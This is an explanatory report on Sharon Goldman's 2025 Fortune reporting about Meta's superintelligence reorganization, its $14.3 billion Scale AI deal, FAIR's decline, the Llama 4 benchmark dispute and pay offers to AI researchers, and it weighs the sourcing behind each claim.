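# Sharon Goldman's 2025 Reporting on Meta Superintelligence Labs and the Competition for AI Researchers

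## Sharon Goldman, Meta and the events of 2025

Sharon Goldman is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the business magazine Fortune in 2025. That year Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, rebuilt its AI operations around a goal it called "superintelligence". The company invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and began recruiting researchers from rivals. Nine of Goldman's articles, published between 15 March and 25 August 2025, cover these events, and seven of them are directly about Meta.

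Goldman came to Fortune from the technology news site VentureBeat, where she also covered AI. According to Fortune, she had written about digital and enterprise technology for more than a decade, for outlets including Business Insider and Forbes. At Fortune she was an AI reporter and a co-author of Eye on AI, the magazine's AI newsletter. In the same summer as her Meta reporting, she also wrote about a copyright ruling, a deepfake of Marco Rubio and AI's carbon emissions. Fortune was still publishing her work in May 2026. By November 2026 it had changed her byline on some older pieces, including *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (2025), to "Former AI Reporter".

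The term "superintelligence" appears throughout this coverage. It means AI that far surpasses human ability in nearly every field, but it has no agreed formal definition, as Goldman (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Three weeks earlier, in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (2025), she had worded it differently, describing a system that could surpass the collective intelligence of humanity, which is arguably a higher bar.

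Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more modest target, is AI roughly as capable as a human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Goldman (2025) listed several definitions in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. The researchers who popularized the term in the early 2000s meant a system that could reliably do any cognitive task a competent human can. Others have since raised the standard from a competent person to an expert. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at many things ordinary adults do without pay, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may be using different definitions.

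### Why Meta was under pressure

Meta's trouble in 2025 followed an earlier success with its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded the research lab now called FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) in December 2013. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Meta looked far behind. In February 2023, FAIR's researchers published Llama, the first of a family of large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text). Meta released these models for others to use and modify. Llama 2 followed in July 2023. Goldman (2025) recounted in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* that it set off a wave of open development and made Meta a serious contender. A product group called GenAI then took over the Llama work, mostly sidelining FAIR.

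GenAI released Llama 4 on the weekend of 5 April 2025. In a launch statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, GenAI's head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said that one of the new models, Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across many widely reported benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. He added that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena.

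LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Because the scores depend only on voters' preferences, a developer can raise a model's score by tuning it to please voters.

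Two accusations were then confused with each other. The first was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions evaluators use to grade a model after training. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* quoted Al-Dahle's answer that this was "simply not true". Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* pointed out that the rumor owed much of its plausibility to the second accusation. People who compared Maverick on LMArena with the downloadable version had found that the two behaved differently.

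The critics were right on the second point, because the model on the leaderboard was customized. LMArena said in a statement, also reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had optimized the entry for human preference. The site published more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review and changed its rules. In Meta's defense, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the old rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the entry's name.

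Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena had let a few large developers test many variants in private and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4. Each score is partly luck, so the best of a large batch tends to overstate the model's quality. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which, as they disclose, builds competing models and enters them on the same leaderboard. The number of variants also does not show how many points, if any, Llama 4 gained this way.

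Goldman covered the dispute carefully at first and later was a little kind to Meta. On 10 April Goldman listed "possibly inflated performance metrics" among the criticisms of Llama 4, along with a rushed release, a lack of transparency and signs that Meta was falling behind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. In June Goldman and Garfinkle (2025) reported in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta's $14 billion bet* that Meta had called claims of gaming the metrics "simply not true" and had attributed the model's mixed performance at launch to early bugs. Al-Dahle had used those words about the test-set rumor, but a reader of the Fortune piece could easily take them to cover the leaderboard as well, where Meta had already acknowledged using a different version.

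Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had eventually admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was hardly neutral, since he was leaving Meta to start his own company and the team he was describing had taken Llama over from the lab he founded. But his account agrees with Kahn's on the use of different models for different benchmarks.

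### From March to August 2025

Goldman's coverage of the hiring contest began before Llama 4. *Inside the AI talent wars where research scientists get multimillion-dollar stock grants* (Goldman, 2025), published on 15 March, described the talent war, the competition among AI companies for the few researchers able to build the most advanced models. A raid on OpenAI prompted the article. Nineteen current and former OpenAI employees had joined Thinking Machines, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The article described Meta as one of several bidders, with Zuckerberg courting researchers in person.

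Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced at the start of April that she was leaving, and Fortune (2025) reported it on 2 April. Llama 4 came out three days later. For her article of 10 April, which discussed the two events together, Goldman asked former employees whether FAIR was in decline.

Two months later, on 10 June, the New York Times reported that Meta was creating a superintelligence lab headed by Wang and was in talks to invest billions in Scale AI. Scale AI's main business was data labeling, in which paid workers sort, mark and rate data used to train AI models. The company had started with self-driving cars, whose software has to learn to tell a windblown plastic bag from a pedestrian. In an analysis published the same day, Goldman grouped the deal with similar ones by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Such deals, commonly called acqui-hires, serve largely to obtain a company's people,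 and the buyer often arranges them as an investment or a license instead of a full purchase. Goldman noted that antitrust regulators find these deals harder to block because the buyer does not formally acquire the company.

Goldman's newsletter of 12 June covered Zuckerberg's recruiting and the reasons a researcher might turn him down. At that point she could describe the Scale AI investment only as a plan. Matt O'Brien reported the final price in Fortune the next day, in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). Fortune ran a good deal of Meta news under other bylines, so later accounts that credit "Fortune" are not necessarily referring to Goldman.

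Goldman and her colleague Allie Garfinkle published their long profile of Wang on 22 June. It included a rumor that Wang might soon run all of Meta's AI work. Erik Meijer, a former engineering leader at Meta, told them he would be surprised if Zuckerberg spent so much without putting every AI team into one organization. On 30 June, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division that brought all of Meta's AI teams together under Wang. Goldman covered the announcement the same day from an internal memo.

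The magazine feature, *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta's AI dream team* (Goldman, 2025), followed on 23 July. It ran in the August/September issue, and Fortune (2025) called it Goldman's cover story. Much of its account of Llama 4 and of Wang's dealings with Zuckerberg repeats the June profile almost word for word. It adds coverage of the new division and the views of investors who knew Wang or members of his team.

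MSL was less than two months old when Wang reorganized it into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure. Goldman (2025) reported the change on 20 August in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* and asked analysts how shareholders would view it. Her article on AGI talk came out on 25 August, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people earlier in the month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in January that the company knew how to build AGI, but by the summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, and was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman mentions Meta only in passing in that article, but the timing is odd, because the rest of the industry was toning down its vocabulary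 in the same week that Meta reshuffled thousands of staff in the name of superintelligence.

### Four kinds of evidence

Goldman based these articles on interviews, second-hand reports of pay, company documents and outside commentary. The strength of her evidence varies considerably, sometimes within a single article, so how far to trust a claim depends on the evidence behind it.

For the FAIR article, Goldman interviewed seven former Meta employees, some of whom asked for anonymity because they lacked permission to talk about the company. For the June profile, she and Garfinkle interviewed over a dozen people who were close to Wang. Some worked or had worked at Scale AI, and others were investors or competitors. Interviews are almost the only way to learn what a lab was like to work in or how a private negotiation went, but the people who agree to them may be biased. People who have left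 a lab are probably more likely than those who stayed to think it was declining, and Scale AI's investors stood to gain from the deal under discussion. Readers cannot easily allow for such motives when a source is anonymous.

Repetition can also make it seem that Goldman interviewed more people than she did. Meijer appears in four of the nine articles (10 April and 10, 12 and 22 June). A former Scale AI manager's remark that there are only a handful of people "that you bet on" for such a job appears in both the June profile and the July feature.

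Pay reports pass through more people before they reach print. In the account in the 12 June newsletter, Zuckerberg made an offer to a researcher, the researcher told Deedy Das, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and Das told Goldman. A candidate weighing several offers has a reason to let a high number circulate. Das gave Goldman one figure and later posted another on LinkedIn that was five times as high, for a narrower group of candidates. A researcher may also refuse an offer, and most of the money usually comes as company stock, with large packages spread over several years, so the headline total is a poor guide to what anyone earns in a year. Goldman generally marked such figures as rumored or reported, but people who repeat them tend to leave that out.

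Fortune itself obtained Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June. Wang's August email is slightly weaker evidence, because Business Insider published it and Meta did not respond when Goldman asked it to confirm the contents. A genuine memo is close to conclusive on matters that an executive controls, such as who reports to whom. On anything else, it is evidence of what the executive wanted staff to believe. Zuckerberg was also writing during a recruiting drive, and he must have known that a memo to so many employees would probably leak.

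The two August articles rely mostly on outside commentary. Analysts and critics can put a company's announcements in context, but they mostly work from public facts, which allow more than one reading. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group told Goldman that Meta depended less on research than on using AI to bring in more daily users. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told her for the same article that Meta was set on building "the best and most powerful AI models, period". Commentators also have interests of their own. Daniel Saks, who argued in the AGI article that the future belongs to specialized models rather than one all-knowing system, runs a company that sells AI agents.

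## What insiders said about FAIR, the Scale AI deal and Alexandr Wang

### FAIR's decline and LeCun's exit

A former Meta employee told Sharon Goldman that FAIR had been "dying a slow death", a phrase she used in the headline of her 10 April 2025 article. She wrote that other former members of the lab felt much the same. Their complaint was about exploratory research, which seeks knowledge without a product in view. A researcher who left in 2021 remembered that people could pitch a project in robotics, vision or speech to a manager and simply start on it. The former employees said Meta had since steadily moved resources to teams building generative AI products and given those teams more computing power than FAIR.

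The lab's history gives them some support. In 2022 Meta put FAIR inside Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. In 2023, according to The Information, many of the original Llama researchers quit after a fight over computing resources with another Meta team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. In January 2024 Meta merged FAIR with the product group GenAI, which a former FAIR leader called a "blow". The first Llama paper had 14 authors, more than half of whom had left within six months of its publication. By June 2025, Goldman and Garfinkle counted 11 gone.

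One of Goldman's interviewees left Meta in 2021 and another in 2023, so neither could see firsthand how the company divided its computing power in 2025. Meta would neither confirm nor deny the claim about computing power. Former employees do hear things from friends who still work there, but the article does not separate what they saw themselves from what they were told.

LeCun, who was running FAIR temporarily after Pineau's resignation, disagreed, telling Goldman by email that this was "a new beginning". He said that with GenAI handling products, FAIR could return to advanced machine intelligence (AMI), by which he means machines that understand the world, reason, plan, and learn as efficiently as animals and humans. Meta also said that its commitment to FAIR remained strong, though in the same statement it justified the lab's long-term research by the products it would eventually lead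 to.

Some former staff were content with the change. William Falcon, who did part of his PhD at FAIR in 2019 and now runs the company Lightning AI, described that period as a honeymoon and the return to product building as natural. Erik Meijer, the former Meta engineering leader, said that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money without conditions, and that it would be "great if FAIR disappears". Another former researcher expected the industry to return to exploration soon. They disagreed about whether the shift mattered, but hardly anyone outside Meta's management disputed that it was happening. Falcon and Meijer make the article more convincing on that point because neither was arguing for the old FAIR.

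Later events mostly went against LeCun's version. Meta did find a successor to Pineau in Robert Fergus, a former Google DeepMind research director with a history at Meta, according to TechCrunch's *Meta taps former Google DeepMind director to lead its AI research lab*. In August the company had LeCun report to Wang, though The Decoder noted that FAIR would continue as its main research hub. On 22 October Meta confirmed that it was cutting roughly 600 jobs across FAIR, its AI product teams and its AI infrastructure teams, according to Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). FAIR's own loss was therefore smaller. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". He spared TBD Lab, the unit that builds the large language models, where many of the highly paid recruits worked, according to Bloomberg's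 *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

On 11 November the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave. He confirmed it eight days later in a Facebook post quoted in The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025). His new company would continue the AMI program, with Meta as a partner. By December he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, according to Smith (2025).

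In April, LeCun had presented AMI as FAIR's future, but seven months later he was taking the program to a startup. His move supports Goldman's sources better than the job cuts do, because the cuts also hit product teams. Still, "dying" was too strong. FAIR survived, and LeCun called its impact "spectacular" as he was leaving, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He also had reasons to leave that did not depend on FAIR's budget. In *The rise of Yann LeCun*, Smith (2025) pointed to LeCun's new reporting line and his long-standing view that large language models will never reason and plan as humans do. Smith also repeats the "slow death" remark but takes it from Goldman, so his article is not a second source for it.

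### The terms of the Scale AI deal

While FAIR was losing people, Zuckerberg was looking outside the company for someone to fix its AI work. Meta had bought data from Scale AI since 2019 and had invested in it in 2024. Goldman and Garfinkle, citing a "source familiar with the negotiations", wrote that Zuckerberg contacted Wang in April 2025 and asked to work more closely with him. Both men have since confirmed the outline on a podcast. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reported that they described a WhatsApp message shortly after the release of Llama 4, a call of about 44 minutes, and a long memo from Wang two days later. In the memo, Wang advised Zuckerberg to rely on a small number of very good people and be willing to start from scratch.

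Wang at first resisted joining Meta. According to the unnamed source, he said that if he left, Scale's investors had to get an immediate and worthwhile return. The talks continued on and off through May, starting with a $5 billion investment in nonvoting shares and ending with $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, also in nonvoting shares, but ones that might later convert. Meta promised to spend at least $500 million a year on Scale's data for five years. If Wang left Meta, the shares would convert at a rate of 1.5.

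Some of these terms are much better established than others. Meta declined to comment for the feature, but the price and the size of the stake were already public, and Evans (2025), a technology analyst, had described the stake as nonvoting a week earlier.

| Term | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| $14.3 billion for 49% | Announced deal, reported by O'Brien on 13 June |
| Nonvoting shares | Evans on 15 June, then Goldman and Garfinkle |
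| At least $500 million a year for five years | One unnamed source familiar with the negotiations |
| First proposal of $5 billion | No source of its own; it directly follows a claim from the same unnamed person |
| Conversion at 1.5 if Wang leaves | No source of its own; it appears in the same passage |

The same person probably supplied the last two terms as well, in which case three of the five rest on one unnamed source.

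Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which values the whole company at about $29 billion, the figure Goldman and Garfinkle gave. That is about twice the valuation of nearly $14 billion that investors gave Scale in May 2024, according to RTÉ. But a former Scale manager told Goldman and Garfinkle that the company had just announced an offer for existing shares at a valuation of $25 billion. Meta's price was only about a sixth higher than that.

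The data commitment, which is thinly sourced, comes to at least $2.5 billion over five years. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, so Meta's yearly minimum would equal more than half of Scale's revenue in the year before the deal.

The feature leaves out details that determine the conversion clause's effect, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose Scale has 100 shares, and Meta owns 49 that would otherwise convert one for one. At a rate of 1.5, Meta's 49 shares become 73.5 and the total rises to 124.5. Meta then owns about 59%, and everyone else's share falls from 51% to about 41%. Goldman and Garfinkle call the clause a "poison pill", which usually means a takeover defense, but it is closer to a retention clause. If Wang left, the other shareholders in this example would lose about a fifth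 of their percentage stake, and so would he on any shares he had kept. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) still described Wang as Meta's chief AI officer on 23 November 2026, so his departure had not triggered the clause by then.

### Why Meta did not buy the whole company

In her 10 June analysis, Goldman compared the deal with three acqui-hires from the previous 18 months. Microsoft had hired Mustafa Suleyman from Inflection, Amazon had hired key staff from Adept AI, and Google had rehired Noam Shazeer, a cofounder of Character AI.

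Meta had more reason than most to want a deal that antitrust regulators would find hard to block. The US Federal Trade Commission had already sued it, alleging that it bought Instagram and WhatsApp illegally to stifle competition. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* also cites that case as background to the deal. A 49% stake without votes gives Meta neither a majority nor formal control. The antitrust motive is a reasonable inference, but Goldman presents it as analysis and does not attribute it to anyone involved. RTÉ said at the time that it was unclear whether regulators would examine the deal. If the conversion clause ever gave Meta a voting majority, regulators would presumably have a much easier case.

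The comparison is a little loose, because Wang took only about ten Scale employees with him, according to Forbes. Meta also got nearly half of a working business for its $14.3 billion, so dividing that sum by the number of hires would be misleading. Still, if Meta's purpose was to hire people, almost all of the value lay in Wang and the researchers he might attract from elsewhere.

### The theory that Meta wanted to deny rivals data

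Some industry observers suspected that Meta had another motive, which was to secure a major source of training data and keep it from competitors. Ryan Kolln, the chief executive of Appen, a Scale competitor, told Goldman and Garfinkle that he doubted it. He said that AI developers benefit from diverse data and that vendors have different specialties, so relying on one is risky. Kolln has a commercial interest in customers using several vendors, but Scale's customers behaved much as one would expect from his argument.

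On 16 June, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said the company would keep working with Scale. Three days later, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing out that work, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). The spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialized expertise. OpenAI had an interest in playing down its dependence on a company that Meta now half owned. But Forbes had also reported that the wind-down had been going on for months, and OpenAI was already using newer suppliers such as Mercor. Reuters reported that Google planned to stop working with Scale too.

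Meta could hardly cut off its rivals' data if they could go to another supplier. RTÉ described a related worry that Wang's seat on Scale's board might let Meta see what its rivals were working on. That would have been useful to Meta only while the rivals remained Scale customers, and the risk gave them a good reason to leave. The more modest half of the theory, that Meta wanted a reliable supply of data for itself, fits the reported $500 million commitment well.

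In July 2025, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and cut about 500 contractors, according to CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta's $14.8B Investment*, which gives a slightly higher price for the deal than other reports. Wang's successor, Jason Droege, then shifted investment away from data labeling and toward helping large companies and government bodies build their own AI applications. That shift is hard to reconcile with a plan to corner the data market. Goldman and Garfinkle had judged the perception of Scale's neutrality to be "all but dead", and OpenAI's exit supports that judgment, but the business survived. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up by nearly 15%. Meta's own purchases may account for some of that growth, so it is hard to tell how well Scale did without Meta's money.

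### Whether Wang was the right person

The people Goldman and Garfinkle interviewed disagreed most sharply about Wang. He is not a computer scientist, and he had told Fortune a year earlier that Scale was not developing a leading language model. Scale's business depended on contractors. A lawyer whose firm was suing the company over labor practices estimated that there were about 60,000 of them. Asked whether Meta's researchers would accept Wang as their leader, one who worked there at the time said, "Nope." A former FAIR researcher thought they would not accept him easily.

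Wang's defenders mostly argued that he could assemble and run an organization. A former Scale manager called him a great recruiter and "a very technically capable guy". Jared Friedman of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Scale, praised the talented team he had built there. They could be right about this even if the skeptics were also right to doubt that scientists would follow someone who had never done research.

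In the magazine feature of 23 July, Goldman added two investors who defended Wang. Alex Ren of Fellows Fund argued that Meta had been wrong to let scientists and product managers lead its AI teams, and cited Sam Altman as proof that an entrepreneur could do it better. Sarah Guo of the venture firm Conviction said that Wang and his colleague Nat Friedman would listen to their researchers. Ren counted several members of the new team as friends, and Wang had started Scale in the pool house of Guo's home. Goldman still asked whether Meta's scientists would be impressed by Wang, but she quoted only his admirers in response and left out both skeptical researchers from her June article, which includes the case against him.

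Meijer spoke on a different subject in each of his four appearances. In April he gave an opinion about corporate research. On 10 June Goldman reported that he had heard that several developers of Meta's PyTorch software had left for Thinking Machines. Two days later he told Goldman that Meta had no leaders who were good at bridging research and product. On 22 June he predicted that Zuckerberg would combine all the AI teams, which soon happened. It is slightly unclear when Meijer left Meta. The April article says that Meta laid off his team in 2022, while the 12 June newsletter says that he left "last year". Both can be true if he stayed on after the layoffs.

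LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Wang learns fast and knows what he doesn't know, but has "no experience with research" and does not know what would attract or repel a researcher (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*). Unlike the former staff quoted in June, LeCun had worked under Wang, if only for a few months. He was also leaving after losing an argument about strategy. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traced his remarks to his belief that larger language models will not lead to superintelligence. LeCun, Meta's best-known researcher, did not accept Wang, but he might not have accepted anyone who committed the lab to language models.

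### Meta's 2026 models as a test

Two of Goldman's sources made predictions that can be checked against later models. Daniel Newman, the Futurum Group analyst, told Goldman in August 2025 that Meta's team would need "a period of acclimation" before it could develop more competitive models. He didn't say how long that period would last, so his forecast was fairly hard to prove wrong. In the July feature, a Meta research scientist outside the new superintelligence team had set a stricter standard, saying that "everything can be justified" if the team made big leaps in frontier AI within six months.

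The team missed that deadline, which fell in January 2026. On the podcast that Witman covered, Wang later recalled that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, was still taking him aside at the end of 2025 to warn him that the coming model had to work. Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since hiring Wang, in 2026. But it did not call any of the lab's models frontier-class until Muse Wonder, which it released on 12 October 2026, more than 15 months after Zuckerberg announced the new division.

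Meta was still behind in November 2026, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. The 44 is for the standard version, not Muse Wonder Full, and a gap in points can't be converted directly into months. But 21 points is a large gap, and Newman's acclimation period seems, if anything, a generous description of what followed.

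Meta did better with consumers. Its Muse app, a personal AI agent, launched in the US on 8 September and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to figures Witman cited. That is consistent with Ren's argument for putting an entrepreneur in charge, and with Newman's view that Meta depends less on research than on bringing in users.

None of this shows how much Wang himself contributed. Meta expected capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, and another leader with that much money might have done better or worse. The researcher who answered "Nope" was too pessimistic if he meant that Wang could not get a team to build competitive products at all. Wang's fans thought he could put Meta ahead of its rivals, but that had not happened by November 2026.

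## Reported pay offers and the movement of researchers between labs

### A pool of fewer than 1,000 people

Wang's defenders said he was a great recruiter, but he had very few people to recruit from. In March 2025 and again in June, Goldman reported an estimate from several industry insiders that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide were qualified to build the most advanced large language models. She does not explain how they arrived at the number, and they may have heard it from one another, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

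Such scarcity would help explain the pay offers. Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Goldman that these scientists could get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million at a Series D startup, a private company that has raised several rounds of funding. He said that had been "unfathomable" four years earlier. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so OpenAI and others had begun arranging tender offers, in which employees sell shares to private buyers. Garett Gentry, a recruiter, said that some startups had raised their base salary offers from $250,000 to $350,000 or more.

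Goldman's March article also covered motives other than money. Many of the people who left OpenAI for Thinking Machines were loyal to Mira Murati, though they could reportedly also sell their stock options almost immediately. The chief executive of the video startup Runway said a few candidates he had lost to other companies later came back because Runway suited them better. Researchers also want to publish. LeCun had told Fortune in 2024 that scientists who can't talk about their work feel they're in a "golden prison". Nicholas Carlini, who was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, complained that getting papers approved at Google had become much harder.

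*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites studies finding that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. That discount is substantial, but small compared with Meta's offers. A researcher who would give up $200,000 of a $1 million salary in order to publish might still accept $10 million for a job that forbids publication.

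### The argument that money was not enough

In her newsletter of 12 June, Goldman argued that money alone was unlikely to solve Meta's problem. The people Zuckerberg wanted were scarce, and many were happy at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where they earned high six- or low seven-figure salaries and had all the computing power they could want. Erik Meijer told her that these companies watch one another's pay closely, so on average it ends up much the same.

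Earlier in the year, Meta had laid off about 3,600 people, roughly 5% of its workforce, after Zuckerberg said he wanted to move out low performers faster. One AI researcher told Goldman that people no longer trusted the company. Meijer thought Meta was bad at turning research into products, and that high pay would not keep people if their peers saw the job as "a black mark on your resume". He said strong researchers choose labs where other strong researchers already work, which adds to those labs' prestige.

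The newsletter also includes much of the case against its own argument. Jack Rae of Google DeepMind and Johan Schalkwyk of the voice startup Sesame were reportedly already on their way to Meta. Menlo Ventures investor Deedy Das said that "a lot more people are mercenary than they let on" and would move for the right price, though he thought many others were already too rich to tempt. Meijer's point about prestige can also work in Meta's favor, because if strong researchers attract others, overpaying for the first ten may make the next ten easier to hire.

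The claim about distrust has held up fairly well. In June 2026, after more layoffs, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, admitted that the company had "undermined the trust" its employees had in their career growth and the value of their expertise, according to Asianet Newsable, citing Wired. But he was writing to Meta's staff in general, and the few researchers with very large pay packages may have felt differently.

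Das was also Goldman's source for the claim that several researchers had turned Zuckerberg down for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter does not mention that Das's firm, Menlo Ventures, is a major investor in Anthropic. His claim may still be true, but the firm stood to gain if researchers believed that the best people went to Anthropic. Tully's figures in the March article also come from Menlo.

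### Where the pay figures came from

Das supplied the first two figures for Meta's offers. He told Goldman that Zuckerberg was calling candidates with a minimum of $2 million a year, and later wrote on LinkedIn that people at big AI labs were getting offers of more than $10 million a year. An AI researcher gave the smaller figure some independent support, telling Goldman that $2 million was "not outrageous at all" and probably low for some specialists. Das is the only source for the larger figure. He called it "liquid money", while Goldman wrote that most of the $2 million would be equity. Both can be true because employees can sell Meta's publicly traded shares as soon as they own them.

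The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, who was trying to keep his staff, on a June 2025 podcast hosted by his brother Jack. Shibu (2025), in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*, quotes him as describing "$100 million signing bonuses". Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025) says he described compensation packages worth more than $100 million. A company pays a signing bonus once, usually near the start, whereas an employee who leaves early normally gives up any stock in the package that has not yet vested.

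Meta's side disputed part of the claim. Beyer, who was moving from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta with two colleagues, said it was "fake news" that they were getting $100 million each. Bosworth told staff at a leaked meeting that Altman was being dishonest, but said Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles. He described the $100 million as "all these different things" rather than a sign-on bonus. The technology writer M.G. Siegler took this to imply that Meta was making such offers to some people, which seems right.

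Wired later reported higher figures, with packages of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said that people had "misrepresented" its pay "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Fortune (2025) reported in July that some recruits could earn more than $100 million in their first year, and that the stock often vested immediately. If that is accurate, Altman and Bosworth could have been describing the same offers, because $100 million in shares that vest on arrival is very close to a signing bonus.

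The Wall Street Journal reported the largest offer, up to $1.5 billion from Meta to Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines. The full amount would have depended on top bonuses and exceptional stock performance, according to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting by 凤凰网科技. Tulloch declined, then joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

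| Reported pay | For whom | Origin | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million–$4 million in stock | Research scientists at late-stage startups | Tully | Not given |
| At least $2 million a year | Meta's candidates | Das, from people Zuckerberg called | $2 million or more |
| Over $10 million a year | Candidates at big labs | Das, on LinkedIn | Over $10 million |
| $100 million | Some OpenAI staff | Altman; Meta disputes it | Unclear |
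| $200 million over several years | Ruoming Pang, from Apple | Bloomberg | Unclear |
| Up to $300 million over four years | A few top hires | Wired; Meta disputes it | Up to $75 million |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Tulloch, who declined | Wall Street Journal | Up to $250 million |

These figures made headlines, so they are a poor guide to the typical offer. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery*, citing the New York Times, put Meta's typical offers to elite researchers in the tens of millions of dollars. An offer's value also depends on Meta's share price and the form of the award. If the price falls by a quarter, shares lose a quarter of their value, while stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can become worthless.

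Meta could easily afford these pay offers. Goldman reported that Zuckerberg was rumored to want a 50-person team. Paying 50 people $10 million each would cost $500 million a year, less than 1% of the $64 billion to $72 billion that Meta planned to spend on its data centers in 2025.

### The 11 recruits and OpenAI's response

The memo of 30 June, which announced the new division, also named 11 new researchers. Goldman wrote that they came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame. The full text of the memo, which Fortune (2025) published two days later, supports Jackson's count:

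- **OpenAI:** Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao
- **Google DeepMind:** Jack Rae and Pei Sun
- **Anthropic:** Joel Pobar, who had earlier spent 11 years at Meta
- **Sesame:** Johan Schalkwyk, a former Google Fellow

Goldman's version contains a small error. It is correct only if Schalkwyk counts as a Google hire, but her own newsletter had placed him at Sesame. *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars* (Paoli, 2025), published in Fortune the next morning, contains a larger error, giving the number of former OpenAI staff as five. The memo also left out Beyer and his two Zurich colleagues, so OpenAI had lost at least ten researchers to Meta.

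OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Chen said he and Altman were talking around the clock to people with offers and were "recalibrating comp", though he would not keep people "at the price of fairness to others". If OpenAI had matched a nine-figure offer for one researcher, colleagues doing similar work would have earned a small fraction as much. The company still started raising pay, which suggests its leaders did not expect loyalty to be enough to keep researchers.

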